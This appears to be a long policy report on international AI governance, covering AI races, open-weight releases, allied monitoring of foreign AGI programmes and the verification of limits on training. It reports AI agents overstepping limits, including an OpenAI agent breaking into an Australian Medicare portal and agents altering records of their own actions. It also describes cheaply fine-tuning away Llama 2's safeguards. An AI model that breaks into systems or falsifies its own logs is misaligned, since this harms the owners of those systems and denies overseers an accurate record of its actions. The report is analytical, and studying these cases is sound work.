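Monitoring is therefore most useful to a government that can offer to hold back if its rival does too. It is most dangerous near the end of a race, if both sides believe that a few weeks' lead would decide the outcome. Nothing so far suggests that small leads in AI are decisive. For years, Chinese models have trailed American ones by some months, and neither side has given up. Self-improving AI could change that by turning a small lead into a large one.

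All of these models treat each competing team as a single decision-maker. A real AGI programme contains managers, engineers and officials who disagree about the risks, and the person who sees intelligence reports on a rival may not be the one who decides how long to test an AI system.

### Do developers move to escape safety rules?

There appears to be no well-documented case of a developer moving a frontier training run abroad to avoid an AI safety law. None of the governments compared earlier requires permission to train a model, so a developer would have little to escape by moving.

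Developers move when a rule cuts them off from something essential. ByteDance and Alibaba train models in third countries because American export controls keep the best chips out of China. In 2025 Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore, where it had easier access to American technology and investors. Both cases involve trade and investment rules, but they show that Chinese developers can work across borders when they have a strong enough reason.

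Companies facing stricter rules have more often withheld a product than relocated. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next models for text and images in the European Union because regulation there was too unpredictable. Its main dispute was over data protection, since it wanted to train on Europeans' public posts. In May 2023 Sam Altman suggested that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the planned AI Act, but within days he said it had no plans to leave.

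The EU's AI Act also gives companies little reason to train elsewhere, because it applies to any model on the European market, wherever the developer trained it. To avoid the Act, a company has to give up European customers or keep the model for internal use. Meta refused to sign the code of practice but stayed in Europe.

Pollution rules provide a longer record. In a 2017 review, Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato found that strict environmental rules had moved some trade and investment to other countries, but that the effects were small compared with those of other costs. Data centres are similarly tied to electricity and chips, but work that needs little equipment is easier to move. In 2016, a New York fertility doctor disclosed that he had used a clinic in Mexico for a procedure that American rules prevented, and said that Mexico had no rules.

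An AI company may not have to move any equipment to avoid a country's safety rules, since it can rent computing power abroad or publish weights through a foreign subsidiary. Companies would be much more tempted to do this if the country began to license training runs. They can also weaken a law before it passes by threatening to leave.

### How an open model reaches every country

When a company publishes a model's weights, users and hosting services soon copy them, and within days there may be thousands of copies in dozens of countries. Someone who wants the model without its safeguards can train it a little further on examples in which it obeys requests it used to refuse, then publish the altered version. The extra training needs only a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train the original model. In 2023, *BadLlama* reported that the safety training of one of Meta's Llama 2 models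 had been undone for less than $200.

Once users have downloaded a model, they run it privately, and the developer cannot see or reverse what they do with it. Releasing a safer version does not remove the copies they already have. By contrast, if OpenAI discovers that a customer is using a closed model to attack hospitals, it can close the account and correct the weakness for everyone else.

Even the strictest country cannot protect itself from a downloadable AI model through domestic rules alone. It can punish its own companies and residents, but a criminal elsewhere can use the model to attack its networks. The European Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market, but it cannot delete copies in other countries. A government that blocked downloads would mainly stop law-abiding users, including the security specialists who need to study the model.

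Closed models can also cause harm across borders, and the EU's strict law did not stop OpenAI's agents from taking over the German wiki.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns of the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor determines the outcome for everyone. Suppose five developers each have a model that is too dangerous to publish, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one of them publishes it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. With 20 developers, it would be about 88 per cent. Different judgements about the same model could lead to its release even if every country had the same rules.

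### What open release has in its favour

Open weights allow independent checks, such as CAISI's private tests of GLM-5.2. Researchers can look inside an open model for hidden behaviour, and a hospital can use one to check its software without sending confidential data to a foreign company. Open weights also make countries that cannot build a frontier model less dependent on suppliers that might cut them off.

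The harm that matters for policy is the harm open models add beyond what people could already cause with search engines, older models and closed models whose safeguards they have bypassed. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that most studies had not measured this added harm. In July 2024 the US Commerce Department also found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and recommended watching for signs of danger instead. Both judgements are more than two years old, and open models have become much better at hacking since.

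A model that lags behind the frontier may add little harm, especially if an equally capable open model already exists. The lag also gives defenders time. If open models take four to seven months to match closed ones at hacking, as UK AISI found, software companies have that long to use the better models to find and fix flaws in their products. But many hospitals and local governments take longer than that to install the fixes.

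The argument is weaker for biological weapons. A model that could help someone make one would be dangerous even if it were a year behind the best model, because protecting a population against a new disease takes longer than fixing software. A sensible rule would therefore depend on what a model can do and how prepared the likely victims are, rather than on how far it trails the best one.

### Common minimum standards

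If two competing countries adopted the same minimum safety standard, neither would fall behind the other by obeying it. In the earlier example, a shared minimum of 0.5 cut the chance of disaster from 70 to 20 per cent. The standard could begin with measures that official texts in several countries already support, such as testing for loss of control, protecting model weights and reporting serious incidents. It would have to cover models that companies use only internally, because some of the worst known failures happened before release.

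The incentives also favour a modest agreement between the few countries that can build frontier models over an ambitious one that the country behind ignores. In September 2026 the heads of several leading American companies supported slowing down so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics replied that government intervention could mainly protect large firms from competition. A minimum safety standard that only the largest companies could afford to meet would deserve that criticism. The greater difficulty is confirming that the other country complies, particularly inside its laboratories.

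A minimum safety standard would do less about open weights unless it also barred everyone from publishing certain models. China would be reluctant to agree to that while cheap open models help its companies win users abroad, and some American companies publish weights too.

### Certifying countries

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues proposed an international body that would certify countries rather than companies. It would check whether a country had adequate rules on AI and enforced them. Members would refuse to import goods that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. A company would then gain little by moving to a lenient country, because it would lose customers and could lose access to chips.

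Aviation already has a similar system. The US Federal Aviation Administration rates other countries' safety oversight, and airlines from a country with a poor rating cannot add new services to the United States. It downgraded Mexico in 2021 and restored its rating in 2023, after Mexico improved its oversight. Mexican airlines depend heavily on American passengers, so the Mexican government had a strong reason to comply.

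Certification would probably work best on countries that want to host data centres but cannot make chips, such as the Gulf states. It would be much weaker against China, which has a huge domestic market and already faces chip restrictions. Access to chips could still be a reward for China, but American officials who want to keep its models behind American ones would oppose offering it. The United States could also ignore a poor rating, since its companies design most of the chips. If Washington controlled the certificates, other governments might reasonably see them as a tool of American trade policy.

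Existing export rules could be a starting point. Congress could have the risk assessments that the Senate's intelligence bill would require before exports also consider the recipient country's AI safety rules. This would not need a new international body, but it would affect only buyers of American technology.

### Giving safety techniques to a rival

In the early 1960s, the United States helped the Soviet Union with nuclear safety, even though they were enemies, by sharing basic designs for permissive action links, devices that stop anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) note in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

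AI safety techniques are often hard to separate from the rest of the technology. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, which makes it less likely to give harmful answers but also more useful. Sharing such a technique could therefore help a rival catch up. Joint work might also expose secrets or give one side a chance to plant a hidden flaw. Bucknall and colleagues consider common procedures, such as standards for reporting incidents, less risky than shared computing systems or joint tests of dangerous abilities. They did not try to measure how much safety each kind of cooperation would add.

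Much of this exchange already happens in public. China has been the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety papers since 2017, according to the same study. It is harder to decide whether to share techniques that companies keep private, such as ways of detecting a model that behaves well only during tests.

Stafford and colleagues found that better safety can also encourage recklessness. In one of their examples, where enmity is fairly low, neither state deploys its most powerful technology if the chance of causing a disaster is above about 20 per cent. If researchers reduce that chance to just below 17 per cent, both states deploy it and the total danger rises. A much larger improvement would make the race safer again. When enmity is high, states are more likely to deploy the technology anyway, so safety research is more likely to help. This is a reason to share safety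 techniques with a hostile rival that is about to deploy, and to be more careful about publicising small improvements to a rival that is still hesitating.

A leader could also ask for something in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) examines a bargain in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries. The name refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear power and inspects their facilities. For AI, the leader might offer medical models or help securing data centres. When the rewards for being ahead are high, the bargain works only if the gap is moderate, because a leader that is far ahead has little reason to share its discoveries and a laggard that has almost caught up has little reason to give up the technology.

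## What is the case for allies monitoring together?

Allies have a strong case for monitoring foreign AGI programmes together, because each holds evidence that the others lack. A Dutch company knows which chipmaking machines it has sold to China, two South Korean companies know who bought their advanced memory, and Britain and the United States have the most experience testing models. Governments seem to have pooled little of this evidence. Their main joint body on advanced AI compares ways of testing models and has no mandate to share intelligence.

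### What each partner could add

| Partner | What it could add | What that would help to show |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Satellites, signals interception, model testers, cloud companies' records | New data centres, and Chinese use of rented chips |
| Netherlands | ASML's sales and servicing records for machines that print circuits on silicon | How many processors Chinese factories could make |
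| Japan | Sales of chipmaking chemicals and equipment, imaging satellites | Whether those factories are expanding |
| South Korea | Samsung's and SK Hynix's sales of high-bandwidth memory | How many processors could become finished AI chips |
| Taiwan | TSMC's order records, analysts who read Chinese | Whether a customer is buying for somebody else |
| United Kingdom | Model testers, signals interception | What released models can do |
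| Germany and Israel | Radar satellites, which work at night and through cloud | Construction that ordinary images miss |

Companies own most of the chip records. A government sees a sale if the seller needs an export licence, but it may have to ask companies for their other records or pass a law to get them. Taiwan could contribute more than chip records. Its analysts could help with problems like the Chinese names that CSET's team failed to match. Its prosecutors investigate Chinese chip companies suspected of secretly hiring local engineers, so they may notice a new project from its recruitment.

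Allies with smaller budgets and narrower mandates have more to gain from monitoring together. Negele and colleagues report that the EU's AI Office started with €46 million, less than half of UK AISI's initial funding, and has no mandate for defence or national security. Few other governments could quickly build a team like UK AISI's "strategic awareness team", which tracks warning signals and briefs ministers and officials.

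Suppose officials want to know how many AI chips a Chinese company could have, and whether any are unaccounted for. The numbers here are invented. Each chip needs two processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating) and eight stacks of memory. Dutch and Japanese equipment records suggest that Chinese factories can supply 1.2 million dies. Taiwanese records show that a front company bought another 400,000. South Korean sales, together with an estimate of Chinese production, put the supply of memory at 4 million stacks. The scarcer part sets the limit:

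most chips = the smaller of 1.6 million / 2 and 4 million / 8 = 500,000.

Without the South Korean records, the estimate would have been 800,000 chips instead of 500,000. If satellite images show working data centres with room for only 350,000, up to 150,000 chips may be in storage, on their way to customers or in a building that nobody has found. None of the partners could have worked this out alone. The gap is only a reason to look further, because it would disappear if the true supply of memory were 30 per cent below the estimate.

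Something similar happened in 2024, when TechInsights, a Canadian company, took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a die made by TSMC, which was not allowed to supply Huawei. TSMC checked its records and stopped deliveries to Sophgo, a Chinese customer that had ordered a matching design. TechInsights could not tell who had bought the die, and TSMC's order records did not show where it had gone. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei.

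### A monthly meeting of ten governments

CNAS's *Red Lines* has the most detailed proposal for an allied group. The State Department would hold monthly meetings with Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany, Israel, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan. Participants would be senior enough to make decisions or directly inform them. Within four months the group would agree on a common way of testing Chinese models, an order for publishing results and warnings, and a process for joint action against Chinese developers. The group would disband if it had no measurable results after a year.

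The US Commerce Department would also publish a security assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release, pass any confidential parts to suitable allies within 96 hours, and report on China's AI industry twice a year. When CNAS wrote, the department had published only three assessments of Chinese models, each weeks or months after testing had finished. CNAS wants Congress to give CAISI $10 million to $20 million a year for this work.

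Three days is long enough to run automated tests, but not to learn how to get an unfamiliar model to perform at its best. CNAS accepts this but argues that a preliminary assessment is better than none when American companies are already adopting the model. The deadline also makes the plan to coordinate publication harder to carry out, because ten governments would have only three days to agree. CAISI could publish first, and the allies could follow with a longer joint assessment.

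The choice of members makes sense for chips because it includes all four main suppliers outside the United States. It leaves out France, even though France's AI institute has an explicit national security mandate, which the EU's AI Office lacks. Taiwan would be one of the most useful members but also the most awkward to include, because none of the others formally recognises it and Beijing objects to official contact with it.

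In *Superpowers and AGI*, CNAS also recommends that Washington open channels on AI with both its allies and China, and use them to discuss the possible arrival of AGI.

### What allies already do together

The main joint body began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. After a meeting in San Diego in late 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States.

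The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has run three joint tests. In the first, American, British and Singaporean experts gave Meta's Llama 3.1 the same public questions on mathematics, reading and general knowledge. The network says the teams met weekly and recorded choices such as how much randomness they allowed in the answers, so that they could discuss the effects on the results.

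The second test, described in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), examined whether models follow safety rules in different languages. The department's list of participants does not include the United States. Testers put more than 6,000 prompts to two open-weight models in ten languages. They found that safeguards varied with language and type of harm, and that AI systems used as judges sometimes disagreed with human reviewers. The third test, covered in the department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), dealt with AI agents that might leak sensitive information, commit fraud or attack computers. The testers concentrated on how to run such tests rather than on ranking the models.

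This work makes it easier for one government to trust another's results. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science turned some of it into advice for independent testers, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). But the work reveals little about a foreign AGI programme. CNAS considers the network inadequate for monitoring one because it works below the level of policy, cannot share intelligence, and includes countries that avoid choosing between Washington and Beijing. Including those countries is also an advantage, since Kenya or Singapore may find a test more credible if its own experts helped to design it.

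Intelligence sharing mostly happens elsewhere. The Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) have exchanged intercepted signals for decades, and since 2024 their cybersecurity agencies have published joint advice on protecting AI systems. What they tell each other about Chinese laboratories is secret. AUKUS, the defence partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States, includes military AI. Pax Silica, an American-led initiative that began in December 2025, includes Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and others. Its main purpose is to secure its members' AI supply chain rather than to estimate China's supplies.

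The State Department does not appear to have published the strategy on allies that Trump's June memorandum required. The nearest thing to a new joint plan came from Paris on 9 November. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), several governments and seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, backed independent assessments, better incident reporting and a public directory of non-sensitive test results. The French presidency announced no timetable or penalties. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reports that Britain wants to make common standards for frontier AI the main subject of its G20 presidency in 2027. Both efforts concern how companies should behave, and neither would let a government see what a rival is building.

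Two countries can often agree on more than a group of ten can. Britain and Australia have signed a memorandum under which their institutes will share findings on what AI systems can do, carry out joint research and exchange staff, according to ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security*.

### Why allies hold back

An agency that shares a report risks exposing the person or the interception behind it. It can instead share only its conclusion and how confident it is, but then its partners may mistake one source for several, as American agencies did with Curveball's claims about Iraq. A code attached to each source would let partners see that two reports came from the same person without learning who it was. Companies could also protect their customer lists by answering narrow questions, such as whether they had delivered anything to a certain address.

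Political trust between allies can also weaken. In October 2025 the heads of the two Dutch intelligence services said they had become more careful about what they shared with the United States. This matters for AI because Dutch records on chipmaking machines are among the most valuable any ally has.

The Dutch company ASML earned about 36 per cent of its revenue in China in 2024. Dutch officials might reasonably fear that any evidence they gave Washington would lead to demands for another export ban, which would cost Dutch industry far more than it cost American companies. CNAS's plan would confirm this fear, since the group that collected the evidence would also decide on joint action against Chinese developers. CNAS chose this design because it did not want another group that meets regularly and achieves little. Governments would probably give more evidence to a group that only collected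 it, and each could decide separately what to do.

Company records are also reliable only if companies are honest. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated export controls through a committee called COCOM. In the early 1980s, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba sold the Soviet Union machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers, and Norway's Kongsberg supplied the control equipment. The companies had misdescribed the goods to their governments. The deal came to light after an employee of a trading company involved in it told COCOM.

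Allies also disagree about how dangerous China is. CNAS suggests focusing on what Chinese models can do, such as carry out a cyberattack without human help, rather than how far they trail American ones. This should make cooperation easier, because a German hospital has much more reason to care about such an attack than about the size of the American lead.

Finally, an allied group might intensify the race it was set up to watch. Chinese officials already object to "exclusive groups", and they could see this one as preparation for new restrictions and respond by hiding more of their work and speeding it up. Knowing more about a rival raises the danger in some theoretical models of AI races and lowers it in others. One ally may also recognise a false alarm before the others, as Britain did with the German atomic bomb, and can then correct their exaggerated fears. Much depends on what the group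 does with its findings. Published test results would give Beijing less reason to feel threatened than joint sanctions would, especially if Chinese developers could use the results to fix faults.

### The Medicare portal

CNAS's *Red Lines*, published on 12 June 2026, argued that Western experts had exaggerated the threat from American AI, although American developers publish extensive documentation and accept outside tests. Six days later, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website.

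Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the case from documents the government gave to parliament. OpenAI's internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, and its task was to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. On 18 June (early on 19 June in eastern Australia), it turned to the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Without a password, it found a way to make the server follow instructions sent through the public page. It read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

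| Stage | Dates in Australia | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 |
| Internal record to OpenAI's email | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 |
| Email to the Prime Minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

OpenAI sent its warning on 10 September to a public tips inbox that staff checked once a day, and they did not see it until the following afternoon. Australia's AI Safety Institute heard on 19 September, after a minister's aide asked whether anybody had told it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about OpenAI's delay but also asked why government systems had not detected the break-in, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

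Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian inquiry that the company had waited because it wanted more facts. He said he now thought it "better to inform even with partial information", and agreed that Australia might never have discovered the break-in without the email. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, and that the company had warned more than 100 organisations worldwide about its agents.

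An alliance that monitored only China would have missed all of this. CNAS is right that testers had neglected Chinese models, but the Medicare case shows that allies also need to know what happens inside American labs.

### What allies can see of American laboratories

Britain probably has the best access of any ally. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary agreements with both institutes. According to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*, UK AISI received unreleased versions of OpenAI's models with some safeguards removed, as well as internal policies and some of the models' written reasoning. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the company's protections against biological misuse.

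In 2026 the Trump administration interrupted this access by telling OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until American officials had judged them secure, and Anthropic did not share its latest Mythos model. The administration reversed the policy in October after British lobbying. Asked how long the new arrangement would last, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that a country relying on another's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

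The European Commission has legal powers to demand documents and test models. These powers are harder for Washington to end, but they mainly cover models on the European market. Australia has no such powers yet, but on 10 November its government promised a law that would require frontier AI companies to accept independent evaluation and report incidents quickly. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the plan does not yet specify which companies it covers or when it would start. Australian security agencies also want companies to train models in the country to give the government "access and influence". Hosting a data centre would not guarantee either, because the company would still control the models and the records of what they did.

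Testing before release might not have prevented the Medicare break-in, because the agent was working inside OpenAI. Australia needed a quick warning and enough technical detail to search its own servers. OpenAI is now searching some 50 petabytes of records for similar incidents, which takes about 7,000 processors and costs more than $500,000 a day. No foreign inspector could easily repeat that search, so allies will largely depend on companies to search their own records and report what they find.

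Allies could agree that a company need only alert one national contact about an incident, and that contact would warn the others the same day. According to Rozen's *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*, Trump's AI task force said in October that developers must report security incidents. If the US does not share those reports, Australia will be no better informed than before. *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) describes an open letter from scientists who want an international registry of serious incidents that would eventually be public. An allied registry would be quicker to set up, and sharing it would not require anyone to reveal an intelligence source.

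### Shared research and a joint AGI project

Safety research is easier to share than intelligence because much of it is public. In July 2025 UK AISI launched the Alignment Project with Canada's institute, charities and companies including Anthropic and Amazon. It began with £15 million for research into keeping advanced AI under control. This money is useful but very small compared with what the leading companies spend on making their models more capable. Outside researchers also need access to the most capable models, because the behaviour that worries them may not appear in weaker ones.

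Some researchers think allies should go further and build AGI together. Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) proposes a project modelled on Intelsat, which the United States and its partners founded in 1964 to run a global satellite communications system. Member countries' votes were proportional to their investment, and the United States started with about 61 per cent. A similar structure for AGI would give the United States most of the control, and its allies a share of the benefits and some say in decisions.

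A joint project would reduce the number of competing teams, which usually lowers the danger in models of AI races. Its members could pool money and specialists, and officials from several countries could object if one leader tried to use the system to seize power. But a voting share only helps if the largest member respects the rules, and a single project would put the most powerful AI in one place. It would also make decisions more slowly. China would probably start its own project in response, as the Soviet Union did in 1971 when it set up Intersputnik to compete with Intelsat.

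The atomic bomb is a less encouraging precedent. Britain and the United States agreed in 1943 to develop it together, and British scientists went to work at Los Alamos. One of them, Klaus Fuchs, passed secrets about the bomb to the Soviet Union. In 1946 Congress cut off nearly all nuclear cooperation with Britain. Close cooperation did not resume until 1958, after Britain had developed its own bomb. The leading country in a joint AGI project could shut out a junior partner in the same way once the system worked.

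A joint project also looks unlikely for now. American companies own most of the world's AI computing power and show no sign of wanting to merge. The US government has hesitated even to let Britain test these companies' models. The allies' best bargaining position comes from the supply chain, because American developers cannot get enough advanced chips without Dutch machines, Taiwanese factories and South Korean memory. The allies could offer the US government their records on China's chip supply in return for prompt incident reports and guaranteed access to unreleased American models.

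## Can rival states monitor each other by agreement?

Rival states can monitor each other by agreement, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for decades, but most of the equipment needed to do this confidently with AI does not exist yet. Inspectors could make up for the missing technology by going into data centres, but they would see much that their hosts want to keep secret. In 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold an official dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for incidents, but they have not announced any way for either to check the other.

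### What makes verification different from spying

Under agreed verification, each state declares what it has, lets the other side check, and promises not to obstruct the checks. This makes the evidence much easier to interpret than evidence from spying. Without such an agreement, an analyst who finds an unknown data centre has to guess its purpose, but if both sides have promised to list every large site, an unlisted one is a violation whatever its chips are computing. Baker and colleagues point out that a state's refusal to cooperate can also count as a sign of a violation, as it does in nuclear non-proliferation.

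Arms-control treaties protected some kinds of spying instead of replacing them. According to Scher, treaties from SALT I in 1972 to New START, which lapsed in February 2026, explicitly authorised national technical means and barred each party from interfering with the other's. In SALT I, the United States and the Soviet Union also promised not to hide weapons deliberately in ways that impeded verification. Neither had to change how it normally built things, so each could still have a roof over a missile factory.

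Later treaties required more help from the state being monitored. Under the START treaty of 1991, either side could ask the other to move mobile missile launchers into the open so that satellites could count them. New START allowed up to 18 inspections a year, until Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

An AI agreement could borrow the SALT clauses almost word for word, with each state promising, for example, not to hide its cooling equipment from satellites. But satellites cannot show what chips are computing, so it would need inspectors or instruments inside buildings from the start. The nuclear powers accepted on-site inspections only in 1987, 15 years after SALT I.

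The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members the strongest formal inspection powers. Any member can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any facility in another member state, which has no right to refuse. Scher notes that no member has ever used this power. One likely reason is that a government would look foolish or malicious if it demanded an inspection and found nothing.

### Checking a limit on training runs

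Suppose the United States and China agree that neither will train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Scher and Thiergart suggest three steps for checking compliance with such a rule: find the chips, set aside the sites too small to matter, and check that the remaining sites are not doing a forbidden training run.

Each state would declare its data centres so that inspectors could find the chips. Inspectors would count the chips and install cameras so that none could be removed unnoticed. They would compare the totals with manufacturers' records and with the estimates that outsiders already make from sales and satellite images. All this could start immediately if both governments allowed it.

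Exempting small sites from inspection is riskier. At the 40 per cent utilisation assumed earlier, a site with 5,000 H100s would need 19 months to reach 10²⁶ operations, so it is of little concern on its own. Ten such sites working together would need only two months. Inspectors might therefore have to watch fairly small sites too.

The last step relies on "compute accounting". Each data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, and inspectors check that too few chip-hours are unaccounted for to allow a forbidden run. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million H100-hours at 40 per cent utilisation. That is 1.5 per cent of the 4.6 billion chip-hours that China's estimated stock of 1.9 million H100-equivalents supplies in 100 days, and 0.2 per cent of what the 14 million H100-equivalents owned by five American companies supply in the same period. If inspectors accounted for 99 per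 cent of the American companies' chip-hours, the remaining 1 per cent would still be enough for almost five forbidden runs.

They would not have to check every hour, because they could re-run a random sample of the declared work. A developer normally saves copies of a model during training. Inspectors would take one copy, repeat the next stretch of training with the declared code and data, and see whether they arrived at the next copy. If a state has disguised a forbidden run as something else, and a false record always fails this test, then

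chance of catching it = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ,

where f is the forbidden run's share of all the work and n is the number of equally large samples. Inspectors would need about 200 samples to have a 95 per cent chance of catching the run in China, and about 1,450 in the United States.

A state that wanted to cheat would write code and data designed to pass the test, and Baker and colleagues list better detection of such fakes as an unsolved problem. The same calculation can also give slightly different results on different chips, so inspectors have to tolerate small mismatches. They need a data centre that both governments trust not to leak what it re-runs, which Scher and Thiergart say would be very difficult to achieve.

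Scher and Thiergart find limiting the connections between groups of chips especially promising, because it requires physical access but no access to code. Inspectors would divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. One group could still answer customers' questions, since text takes little bandwidth, but it would need about 62 years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations alone. To train together, groups would have to exchange corrections to the whole model thousands of times. For a model with 100 billion parameters, each set of corrections is about 200 gigabytes, which would take more than two days to send at a megabyte a second. However, researchers are looking for ways to train with far less communication, and their success would weaken this check.

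### Six layers

These checks concern chips that a state has declared. The parties also have to make sure that nobody has hidden others. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, describe six "layers" of verification that together would cover both declared and hidden chips.

| Layer | What it can detect | What it could expose | Ready for use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Programs that differ from the declared ones | Little if the features work, but models and code if somebody breaks them | Basic versions are common, but serious security problems remain |
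| Devices that read traffic between chips | Traffic that does not fit the declared work | Models and data, unless the device analyses them confidentially | No |
| Power meters and other sensors, with samples re-run | Extra work, or chips that were busy when declared idle | How busy a site is, and the code and data in the samples | No |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that staff know about | Whatever an informant passes on | Yes, but with uncertain results |
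| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between accounts | Trade secrets that staff let slip | Yes, but with uncertain results |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites and projects | Anything an agency can obtain | Already in use, but outsiders cannot easily check its findings |

Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get round the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. They also think that each of the six layers, once fully developed, could verify compliance by itself, and that the layers are largely independent. Their claim of independence is less convincing for the human layers, because a small team of loyal specialists who had rehearsed their answers would defeat both the whistleblower programme and the interviews, and might escape the spies as well.

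Scher and Thiergart seem more optimistic. They write that states could probably verify many AI agreements even if they needed to do so very soon. Most of the methods they describe need years of research first, but they expect states to rely on intrusive inspections in the meantime. A government that wants verification now would therefore have to reveal more than one that waits for better devices.

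Instead of limiting compute, states could agree to test every frontier model for dangerous abilities before wide release. They would then have to make sure that the model in use was the one tested. A protected area inside a chip could run a test that both sides had approved and confirm which weights were tested, without revealing them. But this would prove only that the model had passed the test, and evaluators cannot yet judge well whether passing makes a model safe.

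### Limits on research

If an agreement limits compute but not research, developers will keep finding ways to do more with the compute they are allowed. Some proposals would therefore restrict research as well. Research limits are much harder to check because about half of the innovations behind two leading models needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents.

In his June 2026 paper, Scher lists 28 measures for checking compliance with restrictions on research, but does not decide which research a treaty should ban. He considers three kinds of violator: secret state projects, well-known companies, and individuals working alone or in small groups. For secret projects, he mainly suggests intelligence work, whistleblowers and interviews, along with international search warrants and sting operations in which investigators pose as recruiters for an illegal project.

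Monitoring can go further inside companies that have declared themselves. Auditors could work there full-time, as inspectors have at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Researchers could register their plans in advance, and five or more employees from different divisions could regularly sign a statement that no banned work was going on. Inspectors could also test new models, and if one performed far better than the company's declared methods and compute could explain, the company would have to account for the difference.

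Inspectors could leave much of the reading to an AI system, which would go through a company's code and report only suspected violations, so that they never saw the rest. They would still need to know that the system had examined all the code, that nobody had tricked it, and that it was not sabotaging the checks itself. In July, OpenAI's agents altered records of their own actions, which is some reason to take the risk of sabotage seriously.

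Scher's informal guess, which he calls speculative, is that a ban would cut work on frontier AI to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, mostly because people and investors usually obey the law. The figure depends on people doing the research, because AI systems that replaced them would be easy to copy and harder to detect. However, far fewer people would object to constant surveillance of these systems than to monitoring software on scientists' computers.

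Some of the measures could themselves be harmful. A state that reads researchers' plans before they start work and their papers before they publish would have a powerful tool for censorship. The inspectors and their software might also fail to recognise that a new idea is dangerous.

### A draft treaty on superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most complete example of an agreement that combines these methods. The writers work at MIRI and believe that superintelligence would probably destroy humanity if anyone built it with today's methods. Their agreement is meant to stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, before anyone builds an AGI that can automate AI research.

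The agreement bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The upper limit is low. DeepSeek used about four times that much compute to train R1, and Meta used 38 times that much for Llama 3.1. People could keep using existing models.

No one could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. At 40 per cent utilisation, 16 H100s reach the lower limit in 18 days but need about five years to reach the upper one, so a single unmonitored cluster could not easily train a banned model. A hundred such clusters working together efficiently could reach the upper limit in 18 days. The 16-chip limit leaves room for much research, as half of the innovations just mentioned needed less than half that equipment. This is one reason the agreement also bans some research, including work that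 would make verification harder.

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council governing the agreement, and a technical body would coordinate the checks. Inspectors would begin with continuous physical access to chips, and better devices in the chips would later allow fewer visits. Both countries would also keep their own means of verification, so neither would have to rely on an international body's findings. The coalition would press other countries to join, and could impose sanctions or disrupt a forbidden project.

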